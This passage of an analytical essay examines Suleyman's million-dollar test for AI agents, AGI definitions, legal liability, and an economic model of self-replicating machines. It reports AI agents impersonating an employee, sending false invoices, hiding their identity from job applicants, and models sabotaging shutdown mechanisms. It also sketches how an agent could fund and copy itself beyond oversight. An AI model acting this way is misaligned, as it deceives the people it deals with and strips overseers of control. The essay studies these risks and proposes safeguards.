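Hendrycks and colleagues would give this system 100 points, and it would be an AGI by ARC Prize's definition. It could still do badly on FrontierMath, because most well-educated adults can't solve such problems. It might reach Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale once it had learned enough skills, though it would only have the autonomy of a consultant. On OpenAI's scale, it would be at least a Reasoner. Whether it was also an Agent would depend on whether "can take actions" refers to ability or permission.

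The isolated system would have no result on Suleyman's test, which isn't the same as failing. It would probably not meet OpenAI's charter definition while isolated, because the charter requires a "highly autonomous" system. It might still help its owner reach the $100 billion threshold, because the laboratory could sell its answers, just as companies earn revenue from chatbots.

Morris and colleagues' levels handle these two cases best. They correctly classify the T-shirt program as skilled, narrow and autonomous, and the isolated system as general but not autonomous. Suleyman's test overrates the T-shirt program and can't assess the isolated system. A pass would be more informative if the same agent then had to do something quite different, such as organising a conference.

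### Whether ACI must come before AGI

Suleyman expects ACI to arrive before AGI because running an online business takes many skills, but far fewer than matching people at most cognitive tasks. The agent doesn't need to appreciate music or prove theorems, and it can hire people for whatever it can't do itself. It can also use notes to make up for a poor memory.

Whether ACI arrives well before AGI depends on how far these workarounds can go. Running a business takes memory, planning, negotiation and an understanding of what people want, and a weakness in any of these can ruin the business. If developers can fix all these weaknesses only by building something close to a full human mind, ACI and AGI will arrive at almost the same time. The evidence so far fits either view. Models keep a simulated vending machine running for a year, but they have chosen goods that few people wanted and launched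 websites that hardly anyone visited.

If an AGI can do most cognitive tasks as well as a skilled adult, it can probably do most of the tasks involved in running an ordinary business. It would then already be an ACI, or very nearly one, so ACI couldn't come much later than AGI. Under ARC Prize's definition, the gap could be a little longer, because an AI that learns as efficiently as a person would be an AGI on its first day but might need months of experience before it was any good at business.

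However, AGI could arrive long before any system passes Suleyman's test, because a tenfold return in a few months is so difficult. A Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult, and the median seller would probably fail the test. An AGI's owner might also refuse to let it trade, or a bank might refuse to serve it. But a narrow system like the T-shirt program could pass before anyone had built an ACI or an AGI.

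Hendrycks and colleagues define Self-Sustaining AI as an AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. This is more demanding than ACI in some ways, because Suleyman's agent doesn't have to defend itself. But both have to get resources without much help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI could do that before AGI arrives.

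Suleyman's economic argument doesn't depend on the order. He thinks ACI matters because it could change a great deal of office work before AI matches people at everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a technology needs more than generality to transform society. It also has to keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to other inventions. An agent wouldn't meet any of these conditions just by making $1 million once, and neither would an AGI on an isolated computer.

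Researchers could test which comes first, ACI or AGI, by running the ten cognitive tests on each new model, then giving 20 copies of it $10,000 each to start different online businesses. If a model regularly made good profits while scoring zero for storing long-term memories, Suleyman would have strong evidence that ACI can come first. If models made such profits only after the gaps in their memory and reasoning had closed, Morris and colleagues would have been right to treat his concept as a kind of AGI.

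## Law, ownership and the risks of AI that earns money

An AI that passed Suleyman's test wouldn't legally own the $1 million. The money would belong to whoever had registered the company and opened its bank account. That person or firm would also have the legal duties of running the business, such as paying its factory, employing its staff, paying its taxes and compensating a customer whose lamp started a fire.

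Andon took on most of these duties for its shop and café, and it employs the staff itself so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI alone. But an agent can still cause trouble when it deals with officials directly. Observer reports that when Mona applied for an alcohol licence in Stockholm, it impersonated an Andon employee on the assumption that officials would give a human priority. A false identity on a licence application is much more serious than ordering 6,000 unwanted napkins, because officials need to know whom to hold responsible.

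### Who answers for the agent

Hadfield and Koh ask what legal institutions an economy full of AI agents would need, and leave most of the answers to future research. They begin with identity. A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, which makes other firms more willing to sign contracts with it, but there is no such register for AI agents.

One solution would be to register every trading agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. In Suleyman's test, this would presumably be whoever provided the $100,000. Hadfield and Koh see two difficulties. The law rarely holds people liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen or prevented. And someone who acts through a human agent is usually responsible only for what that agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do.

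"Make $1 million" is so broad an instruction that it is hard to tell what it authorises. Bottleneck told Qwen to make as much money as it could and gave it the Stripe account, and Qwen sent strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck could argue that it never authorised false bills. Anyone who paid one could reply that the invoice looked genuine and that only Bottleneck could have restricted the account. The payer's argument seems stronger, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that owners will always have reliable ways to restrict their agents, and they expect that new liability rules will be needed.

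The other solution is to make the AI a legal person, like a company, so that people can sue it directly. It would then need assets that a court could seize. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) supports a limited form of legal personhood to close gaps in responsibility, without first settling whether AI is conscious. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for the leading AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and recommends control by natural persons, among other measures. Pope Leo XIV, quoted in the L.A. Times, warned that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity".

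The Pope's worry is most convincing when the AI has little money. Suppose a company with $100,000 can sell a cheap heater that has an 80% chance of earning $900,000 and a 20% chance of causing $5 million of fire damage. The company can't lose more than its $100,000, so on average it gains $700,000. If the victims' losses are counted in full, the average result is a $280,000 loss. Small companies run by people already pose this problem, and making the AI a legal person wouldn't solve it. Compulsory insurance might, because an insurer would charge at least $1 million to cover the fires, and the heater would no longer be worth selling.

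Hadfield and Koh also discuss keeping records of agents' past conduct, so that a supplier could avoid an agent that had broken contracts. But agents might erase or falsify their records, and it isn't clear that one accidental breach should exclude an agent forever. An owner could also start an identical copy under a new name, so the records would have to cover the owner and the model as well as the agent.

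Governments might license agents for certain kinds of work, as they license doctors, or let them trade only on approved platforms. To set sensible standards, regulators would need to know how the models behave and why. But AI laboratories keep their training data and methods secret, and governments and universities can't afford to build comparable models to study. Hadfield and Koh therefore think regulators will need access to information that companies now treat as private property.

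### Machines that make machines

Legal responsibility for each agent might still not be enough. Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model in which AI gradually takes over production even though people own all the companies. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) imagine companies whose machines can make either goods for people or more machines. The AI in each machine makes a fixed number, *h*, of copies of the machine, then uses any remaining capacity to make goods. Companies decide how much electricity to give each machine, but the total supply is fixed.

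If *F*(*H*) is what *H* machines can make with all the electricity, people get:

*C* = *F*(*H*) − *H*

The economy uses up *H* machines in each round of production and has to replace them. Ely and Szentes don't give a formula for *F*, but suppose it is 4*H* / (*H* + 1), with machines and output both counted in thousands. With 1,000 machines, the economy produces 2,000 units. Half of these replace the machines and people get the other 1,000, the most they can get. With 3,000 machines, each has less electricity, and the economy produces 3,000 units. All of these are needed to replace the machines, so people get nothing.

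In the efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one copy of itself. A copying error could produce a machine that makes 1.01 copies. If buyers know exactly what the faulty machine's AI does, they pay less for such machines, companies give those machines less electricity, and the faulty machines die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones multiply.

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between, where buyers see only an imperfect measurement of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to *a*, and buyers scrap the copies whenever it is higher than a normal machine could produce. The faulty machines then multiply in each generation by:

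*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

Here *G*(*x*) is the probability that the measurement error is below *x*. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily less likely. If a machine makes 1% too many copies, buyers catch it only 0.5% of the time, so the number of its descendants grows by about 0.5% per generation. If it makes 5% too many, they catch it 12.5% of the time, and the number shrinks by about 8% per generation.

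Large faults therefore disappear while small ones spread. Ely and Szentes prove that some fault is always small enough to spread, however accurate the measurements are. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero.

The proof doesn't establish how quickly faulty machines would spread. In the example above, the fastest-growing ones take about 140 generations to double their numbers, or about 12 years if a generation lasts a month. If the measurements were ten times as accurate, doubling would take nearly 14,000 generations, or more than 1,100 years. Better monitoring can't make the efficient economy stable in this model, but it could give people a very long time to respond.

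The result also depends on several strong assumptions:

- Machines put their own code into every machine they make, and nobody corrects it.
- Errors can be extremely small, and every later copy inherits them.
- Measurement errors become rarer smoothly towards their limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with 1% too many copies 5% of the time, its descendants would shrink, and the proof would fail.
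- The electricity supply is fixed, companies compete on price, and no government inspects machines or bans the faulty ones.

People who were running out of food would probably not let the last assumption hold for long. *The Selfish Machine* makes a related point about evolutionary arguments in general. People choose which AIs to keep, as farmers choose which animals to breed, and may well choose obedient ones even in a ruthless market. But the paper accepts that AIs more intelligent than people could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

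The model has little bearing on a single pass of Suleyman's test, because an agent that sells garden chairs doesn't build its successors. It would become more relevant if successful agents spent their profits on running more copies of themselves. In the model, machines displace human consumption without owning anything, and they don't need wishes or consciousness to do so. A law against AI owning property would therefore not prevent this outcome.

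### The "silicon species"

On 17 September 2026, Suleyman warned on the BBC's Today programme that AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would essentially be a "new silicon species" (Eastern Eye, *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman*, 2026). He said it would certainly compete with people for resources, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'* reports that he expected this however much the machines claimed to value humanity.

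The day before, Suleyman (2026) had published *A warning about 'model welfare'*, an essay mainly about consciousness and rights. He writes that AIs have no feelings or motivations of their own and must remain systems that "accomplish goals set by humans". He criticises the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude because it treats Claude's moral status as an open question. He thinks an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

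In a post quoted by The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026), Suleyman objects that the constitution raises questions about "the sort of compensation Claude is receiving". Paying Claude would be a step towards an AI that earns for itself, but raising the question of compensation is different from paying it. The constitution also describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

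Suleyman has commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. Microsoft competes with it and is also one of its biggest customers, and the L.A. Times quotes him saying that he wants to reduce and eventually eliminate what Microsoft pays it. But he had already given this warning in August 2025, when he wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that AI shouldn't claim a "desire to compete" or to live autonomously. So he was already worried about independent AI when he restated the million-dollar test that December and again in January.

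### Whether the test and the warning conflict

The warning is about AI that can set goals, earn money and own assets. The test clearly requires an agent to earn money. It doesn't require the agent to own assets, because a person holds the bank account. It requires only some goal-setting, because a person sets the main goal and the agent chooses the smaller ones.

Suleyman's two positions are therefore consistent. The test measures what an AI can do when a person instructs it, while his warning is about an AI that acts for itself and keeps the proceeds. Similarly, a client benefits from an accountant's skills even though the accountant could use them to steal the client's money. Suleyman also presented the test as a warning sign, so proposing it doesn't mean he favours what it would detect.

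But developers who build and reward the first kind of AI may make the second much easier to create. An agent that can run a business for months on a one-sentence instruction already has nearly all the skills an independent AI would need. Its owner could then change the instruction and let it spend the profits on itself. Luna costs about $5 an hour to run, and at that rate $1 million would keep an agent going for almost 23 years. That would come close to the Self-Sustaining AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and it would require no change in ownership law, only that the owner stop supervising the account.

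An agent might also resist control to achieve a goal that a person gave it. For example, an agent with six months to make $1 million can't succeed if somebody switches it off in the fourth. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even after explicit instructions not to. He uses these results to argue against training AI to act like a person. But Hadfield and Koh mention that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. OpenAI didn't train o3 on Claude's constitution, so evidently an AI can be hard to switch off for reasons other than a belief in its own rights.

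Suleyman's wording makes this worse by counting a lack of oversight as part of the achievement. Under the 2023 rules, an agent that asks permission before a risky purchase looks less capable than one that buys without asking. He could remove most of the problem by letting people stop the agent at any time and giving it credit for accepting their decision. Otherwise, a developer training an agent to pass would have a reason to remove the controls that Suleyman now wants.

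### What a profit target rewards

In 2023, the science fiction writer Tim Maughan saw a more immediate danger in the owners of language models. HOLO, an arts publication, quotes his advice to be less scared of the models than of their owners, who say things like "the new Turing Test should be can an AI make a million dollars". People choose the AI's target, and they would keep the money it made.

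Google DeepMind's researchers also worried about the conduct a profit target might encourage. The target makes some kinds of misconduct more tempting, although it doesn't fully explain the agents' price-fixing and false invoices, because agents with the same instruction behaved differently. Suppose an honest agent expects to finish with $950,000, and a false claim about its product would bring in another $60,000. The claim adds only 6% to its money but takes it past the $1 million needed to pass. A test that reported every closing balance, instead of a pass or fail, would remove the extra reward for crossing that line.

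Rules against fraud would stop some of this, but agents could also harm people without clearly breaking a law. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which separate pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level in repeated games, and evidence of similar effects at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. If an agent was good at keeping prices high, a company could sell it to rival shops, and customers would pay more without any shop owner having to propose a cartel.

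Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once. Trading algorithms probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A few agents selling chairs couldn't cause comparable damage, but thousands might all order from the same unsafe factory. A trial with one agent can't reveal this risk, and one with 20 could reveal only a small version of it.

### Safeguards for a real trial

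A responsible trial would need a named company that accepts liability for everything the agent does, including actions the company didn't foresee. That company should carry insurance for much more than the $100,000 stake. The organisers should deduct the cost of any harm from the agent's result and publish a list of complaints beside its profits. Serious fraud should disqualify the run even if the agent pays everyone back.

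The agent shouldn't have sole control of the money. A person could approve every payment over a few thousand dollars. This wouldn't take long, since a shop that reached $1 million through nine rounds of stock would need approval for perhaps nine big orders in six months. The reviewer should be able to stop lawful but dangerous purchases as well as illegal ones.

The organisers would also have to stop the agent from buying computing power elsewhere, starting copies of itself or moving money to accounts they can't see. On a date announced in advance, they would close its accounts and keep the business records. If the agent tried to prevent this, they should report the attempt as a finding at least as important as the profit.

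Honesty towards customers is harder to combine with a fair comparison. If only the AI-run shops disclose what they are, curiosity or distrust may change their sales. Every shop in the trial, including those run by people, could carry the same notice that an AI may be running it. Job applicants have good reason to want to know who is interviewing them, and they should get a definite answer. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, and explained to an Andon employee that doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

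Suleyman told the BBC that he wanted independent oversight and better tools for controlling AI. By that standard, the laboratory that built the agent shouldn't be the only one to judge whether its trial was safe.

### Early and in the open

Andon's founders argue that businesses run by AI are coming anyway, and say they would "rather be the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction". In their shop and café, agents have already hidden their identity from applicants and impersonated an employee. Discovering these problems in a café with two baristas is much better than discovering them in a company with 2,000 staff. Early trials also use weaker agents, which can do less damage. Regulators who don't yet know what to regulate could learn from the logs.

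The claim that this future is coming anyway is less convincing from Andon than from an observer. Lukas Petersson has described the company's vision as automating "every part of the organization", and the benchmarks it improves may help laboratories build better agents. The trials also involve outsiders who haven't agreed to take part. The job seekers who received Grok's emails and the people who received Qwen's invoices got no benefit from Bottleneck's research, and some lost time or worried about a bill.

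Small trials with close monitoring still seem worth running. A public race to make the first million would be much worse, since it would attract people who want the prize and care little about supervision. Organisers should be stricter with an agent that is likely to pass than with one that makes basic mistakes, such as ordering too much stock, because the capable agent could do far more harm.

Publishing the logs would also help with the foreseeability problem that Hadfield and Koh describe. The first owner whose agent bills strangers for work it never did may be able to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. If that case is public, the next owner will find it much harder to claim this.
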